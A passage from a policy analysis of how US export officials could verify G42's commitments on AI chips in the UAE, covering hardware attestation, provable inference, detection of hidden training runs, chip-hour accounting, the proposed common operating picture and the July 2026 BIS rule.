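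A match shows that genuine hardware loaded the approved software. If independent experts had already confirmed that this software logs every job, officials would have a reason beyond G42's word to think that the machine's log was complete. Officials would still have to trust those experts, the manufacturers that created the keys and the companies that handled the hardware on its way to Abu Dhabi. Even the largest cloud companies have to trust others. They must verify that their hardware is authentic and "can't do it alone", according to *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by engineers from Google, Microsoft and other companies.

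G42 could use an existing format for this evidence. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard for hardware-attested records of what AI agents do (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). Recording the activity of a cluster of 35,000 chips is a much larger task than recording an agent's, but an open standard would let American officials check G42's records with their own tools.

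### What "token-level tracking" could mean

A language model might split the word "unauthorised" into three tokens: "un", "author" and "ised". To write an answer, the model calculates which token should come next, adds it, and repeats the process. A 500-word answer takes roughly 650 tokens, so a record of every token would be very detailed.

G42 may simply mean that it will count the tokens its models produce. Three weeks before it announced the framework, the company was already calling its data centres "AI token factories" and planning a computing centre that could produce up to 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Essaid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's G42 to build 'agent factory' to manage self-running AI systems*. A signed count would show how much output a cluster produced, but not who received it. An unexpectedly low count might suggest that many of the chips were doing other work.

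G42 may instead tie each request to a customer and log which account sent it, when, and how many tokens came back. This fits the company's word "origin" and is closest to Helberg's description at the hearing, as the embassy quotes it, of a platform that uses "cryptography and end-user verification in order to track every token". The log would identify the account, but G42 would rely on its customer checks to establish who was behind it.

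G42 could also mean proof of which model produced an answer, which would fit the word "integrity" and perhaps "origin". Such proof would be useful if a licence allowed some models on the chips and excluded others.

The most likely reading seems to be that G42 ties requests to customers, because Helberg and the embassy both connect the tracking to authorised users. The embassy's claim that G42 tracks every workload is broader than any of these readings, since many workloads produce no text. G42 has not confirmed which reading is correct, and it could be using all of these methods.

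### Proving which model answered

The quality of an answer is poor evidence of where it came from, because a cheaper substitute model can also write well. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives this as a reason for developing proofs.

A checker can send the same request to a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, but small rounding differences between runs can change the text. In one experiment, researchers ran the same request 1,000 times, with the model always choosing its top-ranked token, and got 80 different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which cites that experiment, describes a way round the problem. The provider and the checker agree on the random numbers that help to select each token. The checker then runs the provider's whole answer through the trusted copy to see which token the copy would have chosen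 at each point. More than 98 per cent of the tokens match. For the others, the checker measures how much higher the copy scored its own token than the provider's, then averages the results over many tokens.

They tested the method on three models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. It detected within 300 tokens when a provider had cut costs by storing the model's numbers in only 4 bits each, with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and on the largest model the basic score could not reliably separate the smallest changes from harmless differences between types of chip. The provider does no extra computing, and the checker can usually process an answer three to five times faster than the provider wrote it. But the checker needs the customer's request and a copy of the model. American officials could easily get a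 copy of an open model, whereas OpenAI is unlikely to hand over one of its own for this purpose.

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a copy. The provider publishes a short code that commits it to one set of model weights, then supplies with each answer a mathematical proof that a model with those weights produced the answer. In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype that does this. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. One H100 can generate proofs for about 110 tokens a second, and an ordinary computer takes about 17 seconds to check the proof for a 1,024-token request, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

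Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that an earlier system would have needed about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a much smaller model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would need about 18 seconds for an answer of that length. The user must still trust the checking program. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs.

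The computing power required is a bigger obstacle to proving every token. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing the answer normally. If G42's planned centre reached 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.16 billion a second, proving them all at FlashProve's speed would take about 10.5 million H100s. That is about 40 times the computing power expected from the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. Proving one request in 10,000 would take about 1,050 H100s.

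Sampling works here for the same reason it works with serial numbers, provided G42 cannot change its records after learning which ones the inspector picked. In a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator therefore commits to all its records before the inspector draws a random sample. Devices on the network cables would capture the evidence, and inspectors would examine it on computers with no outside connection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea within a single answer. The provider commits to the intermediate steps of the calculation with a tree of hashes, then reveals a few steps chosen at random. This gives weaker assurance than a full proof but takes far less computing.

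### Recognising a training run

Any system that counts output tokens has a serious gap, because a training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks while producing almost no text. G42 could also count the many tokens a model processes during training, but a model that forecasts the weather from satellite images may have no text tokens at all. To cover such work, officials would need measurements of the chips themselves.

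Training has a recognisable physical pattern. After each forward calculation, the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward calculation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for this pattern in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second on nine types of GPU. With ordinary workloads, their software was right 98.2 per cent of the time, recognising 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of other work. Collecting the readings does not slow the chips or expose anyone's data, but the result depends on hardware that protects the readings from alteration. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current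 GPUs provide few measurements an outsider can trust.

A sensor on the power supply removes the need to rely on the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded the current flowing into a single H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, the method could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. Weight updates during training were especially easy to recognise.

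Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach that suits an inspector who has a list of permitted work. The software learned only what idle time and inference look like, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short periods that contained training, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. The recordings it learns from need to cover all permitted activity, because when Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time.

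Even low error rates would produce many false alarms across G42's 35,000 chips. If every chip had its own monitor and each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be almost 4,000 an hour, though that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm. A 3.06 per cent error rate would wrongly flag about 1,070 chips when the cluster was doing no training. Officials could ignore brief, scattered alarms and investigate when hundreds of connected chips stayed flagged for days, as they would during a large training run. That should work much better than judging each chip alone, but someone would need to test it on a full cluster, because the largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's tests had eight GPUs.

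The task may also get harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference could become more alike as AI methods change. G42's customers are allowed to train models, so a detector can show officials only that a training run took place. They would still need the log to find out whose it was.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Officials can also add up the declared jobs and see how much of the cluster's time is left over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing that took place, little is left for a large undeclared run.

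One chip running for one hour supplies one chip-hour. For the 35,000 GB300s that Commerce approved for G42, a 30-day month gives:

35,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 25.2 million chip-hours

If G42's records left out 2 per cent of that time:

25.2 million × 0.02 = 504,000 chip-hours

504,000 ÷ 720 hours in the month = 700 chips

A record that is 98 per cent complete could therefore leave out the work of 700 chips running all month. That is three and a half times the number at which BIS's November rule starts to apply to Chinese-owned customers. It is also more than enough computing to train a model like the largest Llama 2.

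But the chips may have done no work during the missing hours. If an average of 350 chips are out of use for repairs during the month, that accounts for 252,000 chip-hours. If each of the others also waits 15 minutes a day for its next job, that adds about 260,000. The total slightly exceeds the 504,000 missing hours. The figures are invented, and G42 has not published its real ones, but delays of this size would not be surprising on a large cluster.

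Inspectors could not distinguish between these explanations using the total alone, so they would need to know which chips were missing from the record, and when. Thousands of gaps lasting a few minutes each, scattered across the cluster, would look like ordinary waiting. A large training run needs many chips working together, so 700 neighbouring chips missing for the whole month would be much more worrying. So would a single 14.4-hour gap across all 35,000 chips, which also comes to 504,000 chip-hours. G42 could make the check easier by logging idle time and repairs as carefully as it logs jobs. Inspectors could then compare a claimed repair with the service record for that serial number, or a claimed idle period with the power the chip drew.

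Counting operations instead of hours introduces another innocent difference between the declared and actual totals, because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. Counting chip-hours avoids this mismatch because a chip is counted as busy even when it is repeating a calculation. The problem returns if inspectors estimate how many hours a declared job should have taken.

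Future chips might do much of this accounting themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes secure hardware that issues a receipt for each job. An operator could combine a month's receipts to show that they add up to the cluster's full capacity, without revealing each job's details. That could eventually give G42 the kind of system it described in February, but the hardware is still in early design.

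### Tracking and customer privacy

If G42 tracked tokens by keeping a copy of each one, it would have all its customers' prompts and the models' responses. A hospital or bank would have good reason to refuse this. G42 could instead record only the account, time, model and number of tokens, which is enough for billing and for much of the chip-hour accounting. But those records could be identical for a hospital summarising patient notes and a weapons laboratory summarising test results.

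A compromise would be to store a hash of each request and let the customer keep the text. If officials had a legal reason to examine a request, the customer could produce it and the officials could check it against the hash. This protects everyone else's requests, but it works only if the customer keeps the text and agrees to hand it over or can be made to.

Some customers will want more protection than that. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that encryption normally protects a request in storage and on the network, but the text is readable in the computer's memory while the model processes it. Confidential computing uses protected hardware to secure the text during processing too. The Canadian company Cohere sells such a service and says it keeps customers' data hidden even from Cohere itself. Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors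 can confirm that it does not log or leak the data.

G42 would have to satisfy both export officials who want a log and customers who want no trace of their data. Attestation could help with both by showing that the machines run published software that records token counts and discards the text. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes two protocols in which the method that hides a request from the provider also helps to verify the answer. Both have limitations, but they give some hope that the two aims are compatible. If the text is hidden, however, nobody at G42 could read it to see what a customer was doing.

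### An accurate record of an unlawful job

Suppose G42 has solved all these problems, and its log shows that the hypothetical customer Dune Speech used 144 chips for three months to train a model. Attested software wrote the entry, nobody has altered it, and the chip-hours add up. Officials still cannot tell from the log whether a business in Shenzhen owns Dune Speech, or whether the model is for recognising speech or guiding missiles.

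A change in the law can also affect whether a rental needs a licence without affecting what the log records. When BIS's November rule took effect, a large rental to a Chinese-owned company could need a licence that it had not needed the day before, but the log entries for the two days would differ only in their dates.

The log would be most useful after another source had revealed a problem. If an investigator traced Dune Speech to its Chinese parent a year later, the entries would show how many chips the company had used and on which days. As long as BIS had kept its copies of the codes, G42 could not reduce those figures without breaking the hash chain. BIS could then work out whether and when the data centre had passed the licensing threshold.

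## Showing the results to US officials

American officials can use G42's records only if they can read them in time to act. G42 wants the common operating picture (COP) to make that possible, but it has not published a design. Before anyone builds the COP, G42 and the two governments have to agree on what data G42 shares, how often and in what form, who checks it, and who responds when something looks wrong.

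### Which records G42 would share

The inventory should be the easiest part to share. It would give each chip's serial number, its building and rack, and the time of its last successful location check, and need not mention customers. BIS would need the full list, not just a total, to compare it with sales records. The main argument against sharing the full list is physical security. Iran has attacked data centres in the UAE, and a leaked inventory would help it target the buildings with the most chips. G42 could identify each building by a code and deliver the key separately.

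Usage records are more sensitive. A rival could use them to learn that a company had started training a large model, or to estimate what it was spending. American cloud companies at the campus compete with one another, so they may object as strongly as G42 does to sharing these records.

G42 sells, or hopes to sell, to governments. Its Digital Embassies service promises them "full legal authority and control" over their data wherever the computers are (G42, 2026). A log of chip-hours need not contain any of that data, but a government might still not want US officials to know when its ministries were busy.

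The UAE has a similar objection. Semafor traces G42's work on secure systems to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to hand over customer information under subpoena in criminal investigations, even if they store it abroad. China has comparable laws, and the UAE saw such laws as a threat to its authority over its data. G42 therefore developed its security partly to keep foreign governments out, but the COP would let the US government see into its systems.

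G42 could avoid most of these objections by sending summaries, such as a statement that it had confirmed the location of 99.4 per cent of its chips and found no unauthorised users. Busy officials might also prefer summaries. But they would then be relying on G42's judgement of who counts as unauthorised, which is one of the things they need to check.

A reasonable compromise would be to share the whole inventory but identify customers in the usage records only by number. Officials could see that customer 88 was using 300 chips and ask for its file. They would also need to know the countries where each customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, because BIS's November rule depends on those facts. Without them, officials couldn't tell which customers were Chinese-owned.

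### How often officials need the data

The UAE Embassy advertises "real-time" visibility, but only some of the data needs to be that fresh. A cargo flight from Abu Dhabi to southern China takes seven or eight hours, so an hourly location check could detect a theft before the chips landed, while a daily check might not. Large training runs usually last for weeks, so a daily usage report is enough to spot most of them. Ownership changes even more slowly, so G42 could update it monthly and whenever it learned of a sale.

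Sending usage data live would expose more about customers and produce more false alarms, with little benefit in most cases. It would help most when officials were already investigating someone.

### Who checks the data and who responds

The embassy says the COP serves "US partners", which could mean American companies as well as American officials. Microsoft and Nvidia have engineers who could interpret the data. But Microsoft owns part of G42 and Nvidia sells it chips, so a serious breach would be bad for both. An independent auditor would have less at stake, provided G42 could not dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

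BIS has the clearest responsibility but too few staff. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for money to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and its officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, says BIS went through layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025. A live display would be no better than a monthly report if nobody watched it, so BIS would need software that picks out the few events staff should review.

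Someone also has to act on what the software finds. An American official cannot order a guard in Abu Dhabi to open a door or make G42 disconnect a customer on the spot. Emirati authorities can, and they are likely to insist on making such decisions themselves. They could also act faster than an American agency. But G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so Emirati investigators would be examining a company run by one of the most powerful people in their government.

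The UAE already accepts some American enforcement on its soil. As the UAE Embassy points out, US customs officers conduct inspections and enforce US law at a facility in Abu Dhabi for travellers bound for the United States. This is a smaller concession than admitting an inspector to a guarded data centre at short notice, because the travellers have chosen to go to America, but it suggests that the UAE will share some control when it gets something valuable in return. The two governments could agree in advance which alerts would entitle an American inspector to enter, and how quickly.

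### If 200 chips stopped reporting

Suppose BIS receives an hourly list of which of G42's 35,000 chips have replied, and one hour 200 chips don't reply. They would be worth about $9 million at the price of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported. G42 could expect to replace about 160 faulty chips a year, so 200 separate failures in an hour are very unlikely. Either something the chips share has failed, such as a network switch or a cooling pump, or someone has switched them off, moved them or disconnected them from the monitoring system.

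If G42 shared only a percentage, officials would see the figure drop from 100 to 99.4. They would get no alert from a warning set at 99 per cent, which would take more than 350 missing chips to trigger. With the full list, software could detect that all 200 chips had stopped replying in the same hour and were in neighbouring racks.

The software should alert BIS and G42 at the same time, so that G42 cannot choose which alerts to report. BIS might then give the company four hours to explain each one.

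An independent power meter would quickly show whether the chips were still running, because three racks of GB300s can draw roughly 400 kilowatts. If the power had dropped to zero, the chips would be off or gone. If it had not, a network fault might be blocking the replies, or someone might have disconnected the chips from the monitoring to run a hidden job. The meter could not distinguish between these, so BIS would need the network records or a visit.

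If G42 blames a power shutdown on a cooling pump, it should be able to produce a repair order and temperature readings from before the shutdown. If all 200 chips replied by the afternoon, each with a valid signature and from the right distance, BIS could close the case without sending anyone.

But suppose only 160 come back, and G42 says the other 40 are damaged and in its repair room. BIS's export control officer arrives the next day. At five minutes a chip, checking the 40 serial numbers would take about three hours and 20 minutes. To rule out replicas, the officer should also ask staff to switch on any chip that still works and have it sign a new random number. Dead chips cannot sign, so the officer would have to examine them or send them to the manufacturer.

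If the officer finds 28 chips and nobody can account for the other 12, US officials face a policy decision. Twelve GB300s are too few to train a leading AI model, but their loss from a locked building would mean that several controls had failed. BIS might demand a full inventory, try to delay the next delivery or open an investigation with the Emirati police. The State Department might prefer to raise the matter quietly with a partner it has praised in public. Unless the agencies have already agreed who decides, the case could stall.

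Faster alerts would not prevent such a delay, as Commerce's slow response to its own suspicions about Megaspeed suggests.

### What exists so far

In November 2025 G42 referred to a COP as already developed, but in February 2026 it announced one as a future project, so the public record does not show steady progress from plan to working system.

The two governments then discussed the subject directly. In their 2025 framework, they had agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out and monitor the cooperation, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The earliest publicly reported meeting seems to have been on 26 March 2026, about ten months after the framework. The State Department described it in an emailed statement, which Bloomberg quoted on 6 April in *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint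 Meeting* (2026).

The department called G42's RTE "already operational". This is the best official support for the RTE, but a system can be operational without being secure, and the US government helped guide the RTE's development. The department wrote only that G42 and its US partners "are exploring" a COP as "an additional mechanism". This is weaker than Helberg's statement to Congress six weeks earlier that G42 had "agreed to build" one. G42 may have agreed to the idea in February and still been working out what to build in April.

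The department also linked the UAE's continued access to American chips to "demonstrable security compliance", and both sides agreed to "deepen technical exchanges" on export controls and investment screening. Neither government seems to have published the results of those exchanges. Helberg and Core42's chief executive spoke at the Washington dinner on 1 June, but the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's summary does not mention the COP. This is weak evidence about whether the COP came up, since the dinner was private and the summary is short.

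A month later, Emirati officials began to describe the COP as a working system. Jawaher Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in the United States, wrote on 1 July in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026) that it "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" over American chips in the UAE. G42 had used the phrase "continuous, verifiable visibility" in February to describe something it intended to create, so Almheiri may have restated the company's promise in the present tense without having seen a finished system.

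The UAE Embassy's undated page is more cautious in one respect, saying that G42 "is piloting" the COP. The page mentions July's change to the export rules, so the embassy must have written or updated it in that month or later. It also dates Helberg's February 2026 testimony to 2025, a small mistake that suggests the embassy may not have checked the page carefully.

G42 has probably tested some version of the COP since the spring. It is unknown how many chips the test covers or whether any American official has used the COP. Neither G42 nor either government appears to have named a supplier, published an audit or held a public demonstration. In a simple demonstration, American officials could choose a rack, ask G42 to disconnect it and time how long the alert takes to reach them.

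The closest thing to an outside look at G42's security came in late 2024, before the framework existed, when the CSIS researchers toured a data centre used by G42 and Microsoft. Representatives of the two companies told them that the centre's controls matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this, but they questioned whether commercial security would be enough against hackers working for a state. They were policy scholars, and the UAE embassy had helped arrange some of the trip's meetings, so the tour was not a security assessment.

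| Part of the framework | Claimed status | Source of the claim | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | "Already operational" in April 2026 | State Department, quoted by Bloomberg | No published audit; CSIS toured one site in 2024 |
| Customer screening | In use by October 2025 | Semafor | None published |
| Location checks | Planned in February 2026 | G42 | None published |
| Cryptographic tracking | Planned in February 2026; later described as in use | G42; UAE Embassy | None published |
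| COP | Under exploration in April 2026; later a pilot | State Department, quoted by Bloomberg; UAE Embassy | None published |
| Regular contact with regulators about the framework | Planned in February 2026 | G42 | None published |

BIS may privately hold some of this evidence, because G42's November 2025 approval came with reporting requirements. The American Security Project wants BIS to explain what Gulf companies must report. Just Security argues that the July 2026 rule left the US government with less visibility in the Gulf. If so, the COP became more important to Washington before anyone had publicly shown that it worked.

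Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July, the day BIS published the rule, but his prepared testimony does not mention the UAE. Two Democrats on the committee, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 19 August that "significant concerns" remained about whether companies such as G42 had adequate safeguards against diversion to China. They asked for a response by 2 September explaining what changes in the UAE's conduct had persuaded the department, and requested its internal assessments and the text of any agreements with the Emirati government (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Meeks is the committee's senior Democrat and would normally become its chairman in January 2027.

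## Making the promises enforceable

G42 could legally stop sharing its records with US officials unless a licence or rule required it to continue. BIS can deter a company from breaking its promises by making its supply of chips conditional on keeping them, and the Commerce Department set such conditions for G42 in November 2025. Eight months later, BIS changed its rules so that G42 no longer needed a licence.

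### How a licence gives a promise force

When BIS grants an export licence, it can require the buyer to keep the chips in a particular building, refuse certain customers or submit an inventory every three months. The licence normally goes to the exporter, such as a server maker, which must tell the buyer in writing which conditions apply to it. Anyone who then breaks a condition violates US export law.

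Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of BIS's powers, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. If G42 lost 12 GB300s worth $45,000 each, the maximum fine would be about $1.1 million. The US government might struggle to collect a fine in Abu Dhabi, but it can stop future deliveries. G42 has sought 100,000 chips a year, which would cost about $4.5 billion at the same price, so losing access to them would hurt far more than the fine.

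Conditions also have to be specific. G42 and BIS could argue for months about whether a daily report counts as "continuous" visibility. They would have much less to argue about if a licence required G42 to report any chip that had been silent for four hours.

Commerce has never published the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it attached to the November approval. The Free Press Journal's *America Opens The Gate For Advanced Chips To G42* reports that the chips would run in the RTE, which it describes as approved by Commerce. The licences therefore probably required the RTE, but probably not the cryptographic tracking, which G42 announced three months later. If so, the licences made G42's older promises legally binding, but not its promise of tracking, which impressed Helberg most.

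The approval also capped G42's purchases at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. To buy more, G42 would have had to return to Commerce, which could have checked how well G42 had handled the first chips.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS removed that check on 10 July 2026 with a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups that help determine how easily exporters can send them sensitive goods. The UAE had been in D:3, which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which covers concerns about missiles. The rule moved it to A:5, a group of close partners. Exporters can send many military, space and industrial items to A:5 countries under a standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), without applying for a licence each time. For the UAE, BIS limited STA to the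 government and companies it has approved.

On its own, the move would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips for almost every buyer in the UAE, because BIS applies that requirement to D:4 countries but not to A:5 countries. BIS therefore wrote an exception for the UAE, under which exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips there unless "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are approved. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods, not a freight company that handles them on the way.

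The result is different treatment for different recipients:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other items under STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
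| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed | No | Not applicable |

MGX, the investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon heads, still needs licences, so BIS could attach security conditions to its chips, which it can no longer do for G42's. But BIS promised to treat MGX's applications favourably before seeing them, and the rule doesn't explain why. The promise covers semiconductors and servers and has no expiry date.

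The rule does not limit how many chips G42 can buy, and it leaves the address column blank for G42 and Core42. A note to the list, although worded for STA, indicates that approved companies can receive items at any of their addresses in the UAE. An inspector therefore cannot use the rule to find out which buildings should contain the chips.

BIS expects the whole rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving an estimated $950 in paperwork. But each application gives BIS a chance to ask questions and set conditions, and a single one can cover thousands of chips.

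Approval "does not overcome" the licence requirements in part 744 of the export regulations, which cover certain weapons and military uses as well as buyers on the Entity List. If a server maker knew that Core42 was buying chips for a Chinese missile laboratory, it would still need a licence. These requirements depend heavily on what the exporter knows, and an exporter will rarely know more about Core42's customers than Core42 does. In advice that Conventus Law republished, the law firm Skadden tells exporters to confirm that every end user is approved and to continue their usual checks on end use.

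The rule does not mention the RTE or the COP. It does not require G42 to track its chips, log their use or show anything to American officials. G42 could abandon the framework that Helberg praised in February and still qualify for chips under the rule's text, although BIS could respond by amending the list.

The unpublished agreements between the two governments may contain stronger obligations. Until someone publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether the UAE has promised to keep G42's safeguards in place.

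### Three shipments

Suppose a server maker wants to send ten racks, containing 720 GB300s, to Abu Dhabi in January 2027.

In the first case, Core42 wants the chips to train its own language model. It is both the ultimate consignee and the only end user, and it is on the approved list, so the server maker does not need a licence as long as no part 744 controls apply. The server maker would need one if it shipped the same racks on 7 April and BIS had not extended Core42's approval.

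In the second case, Core42 wants the chips for a customer not on the list, such as Dune Speech, the hypothetical speech-recognition company. If Dune Speech buys the racks and pays Core42 only to house and power them, Dune Speech is an end user and the shipment needs a licence.

The answer is less clear if Core42 owns the racks and Dune Speech rents them over the internet. The export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. Dune Speech would use the chips but never receive them, which suggests that Core42 is the only end user. BIS's past position that cloud services were not exports supports this reading. The list itself also supports it, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to huge numbers of customers, and their approval would be almost useless to their cloud businesses if every customer had to be on the list too.

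The opposite reading has some support. BIS wrote "all end users", so it expected some shipments to have more than one. If Dune Speech had exclusive use of the 720 chips for their whole working life, renting them would differ little in practice from owning them. The rule does not address this case, and a cautious exporter would ask BIS before shipping.

If Dune Speech has a Chinese parent, BIS's November rule on remote access applies. The rental would be well above the rule's threshold of about 200 GB300s, so the server maker would need a licence if it knew about the plan.

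In the third case, the buyer is a private hospital group that is not on the list and wants the chips in its own data centre. The shipment needs a licence, despite the UAE's new status. A state-owned oil company would also need one, because the government's exemption does not cover companies it owns or its contractors. Khazna, G42's data centre subsidiary, may need one too, because the rule extends the approval of American companies to their subsidiaries but for G42 mentions only G42 Cloud Technology and Core42.

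The hospital group could ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review licence applications.

The group could also more easily rent 720 chips from Core42, without applying to BIS, if cloud customers are not end users. The licence requirement for unlisted companies would then restrict who can own the machines but not who can use them, and American officials would have to rely on Core42's customer checks.

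### Whether the safeguards survived

Just Security argues that G42 can now buy "millions of AI chips" without the security conditions on its earlier shipments, and that the limits on Chinese remote access ended along with the licences that contained them. It finds no new security commitments from the UAE in return and no visible concession on the country's relations with China or Russia.

The rule's text supports the main point, because a company that needs no licence has no licence conditions to obey. The conditions on chips G42 already had may also have ended, because the export regulations generally end a licence's conditions once the same shipment could go without a licence. Commerce may have kept some of those conditions in a separate agreement, however. Just Security writes that only a first batch had reached G42 before July, so most of the chips G42 eventually owns could arrive without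 any conditions.

Most Emirati companies still need licences, so Just Security overstates the change when it says the administration is lifting restrictions on the UAE's chip purchases in general. BIS's November rule has since restored one of the lost protections for large rentals to Chinese-owned companies, but it does not replace the reporting that Commerce had required from G42.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, answered similar criticism on 19 July. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that he was correcting "inaccurate" commentary. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026) reports his argument that the UAE's new status would not loosen Core42's safeguards, which were built with help from the US government and Microsoft. He described the physical and digital security as a "gold standard". G42 also promised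 to keep "rigorous safeguards" when it welcomed the rule, but its short statement did not mention the RTE, the COP or reports to American officials.

Al Kaissi described what Core42 intends to do, while Just Security focuses mainly on what Washington can make it do, and both could be right. If a large customer offered Core42 a lucrative contract but refused to let it log the work, Core42 would have to turn the customer away or break the law if its licence required logging. Without that requirement, Core42 could choose whether to accept the contract on those terms.

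Core42 still has a good reason to refuse the contract, because its approval ends in April and BIS could decline to renew it after a scandal. For now, this incentive is probably a stronger protection than Al Kaissi's assurance. It would weaken if BIS gave the company permanent approval, and it works only if BIS would find out about the scandal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's own reasons for the rule are mostly military and commercial. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also reports that the UAE has reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. The rule adds that the UAE is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and has more than $1 trillion invested in the United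 States.

On security, BIS points to the UAE's "commitment" to preventing diversion, its export controls and the American export control officer posted there. These are relevant, but none is evidence that G42's data centres are secure, and BIS cites no audit or inspection of the company. According to The Jerusalem Post, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure".

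According to the same account, Emirati officials approached the White House after the war began and pointed to India, which had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. Their argument fits the reasons BIS gave and suggests that the rule was largely a reward for an ally. Rewarding an ally can be reasonable, but it does not make G42's monitoring more reliable.

### The April 2027 deadline and US ownership

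The approvals for G42 and Core42 last for 270 days. In explaining the rule, BIS writes that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. The binding text is stricter because it ends both approvals automatically on that date unless BIS issues a notice, and it does not mention becoming American. G42 could therefore sell itself to American investors in March and still lose its approval if BIS did nothing.

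The expiry affects future shipments. The rule does not require G42 to return chips it has already received or to accept new conditions on them, so the company has an incentive to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April. Money, Nvidia's production and unfinished buildings will probably limit those deliveries more than the law does.

BIS does not define "U.S. companies". The term could mean companies headquartered in the United States, which is the test BIS uses for Amazon and the other American firms on the list. It could also mean companies incorporated there or companies with mostly American owners. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to have mostly American owners, according to the Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarises.

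On 4 September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included an American majority shareholder or a new entity set up in the United States, and G42 had not made a final decision. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which describes the report, notes that G42 declined to comment and did not deny the talks. A day earlier, Bloomberg had reported that G42 was talking to potential investors about raising billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). The two reports may describe the same effort. No sale appears to have followed by early December, four months before the deadline.

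American ownership could make G42 easier to regulate. An American parent company would have records, bank accounts and directors within reach of US courts, which could issue subpoenas and fines that are hard to enforce in Abu Dhabi. But American owners would not necessarily control the company. If G42 sold 51 per cent of its shares to dozens of American funds, each with a small holding, Sheikh Tahnoon could stay on as chairman and choose the chief executive. The chips and the people running them would also remain in the UAE.

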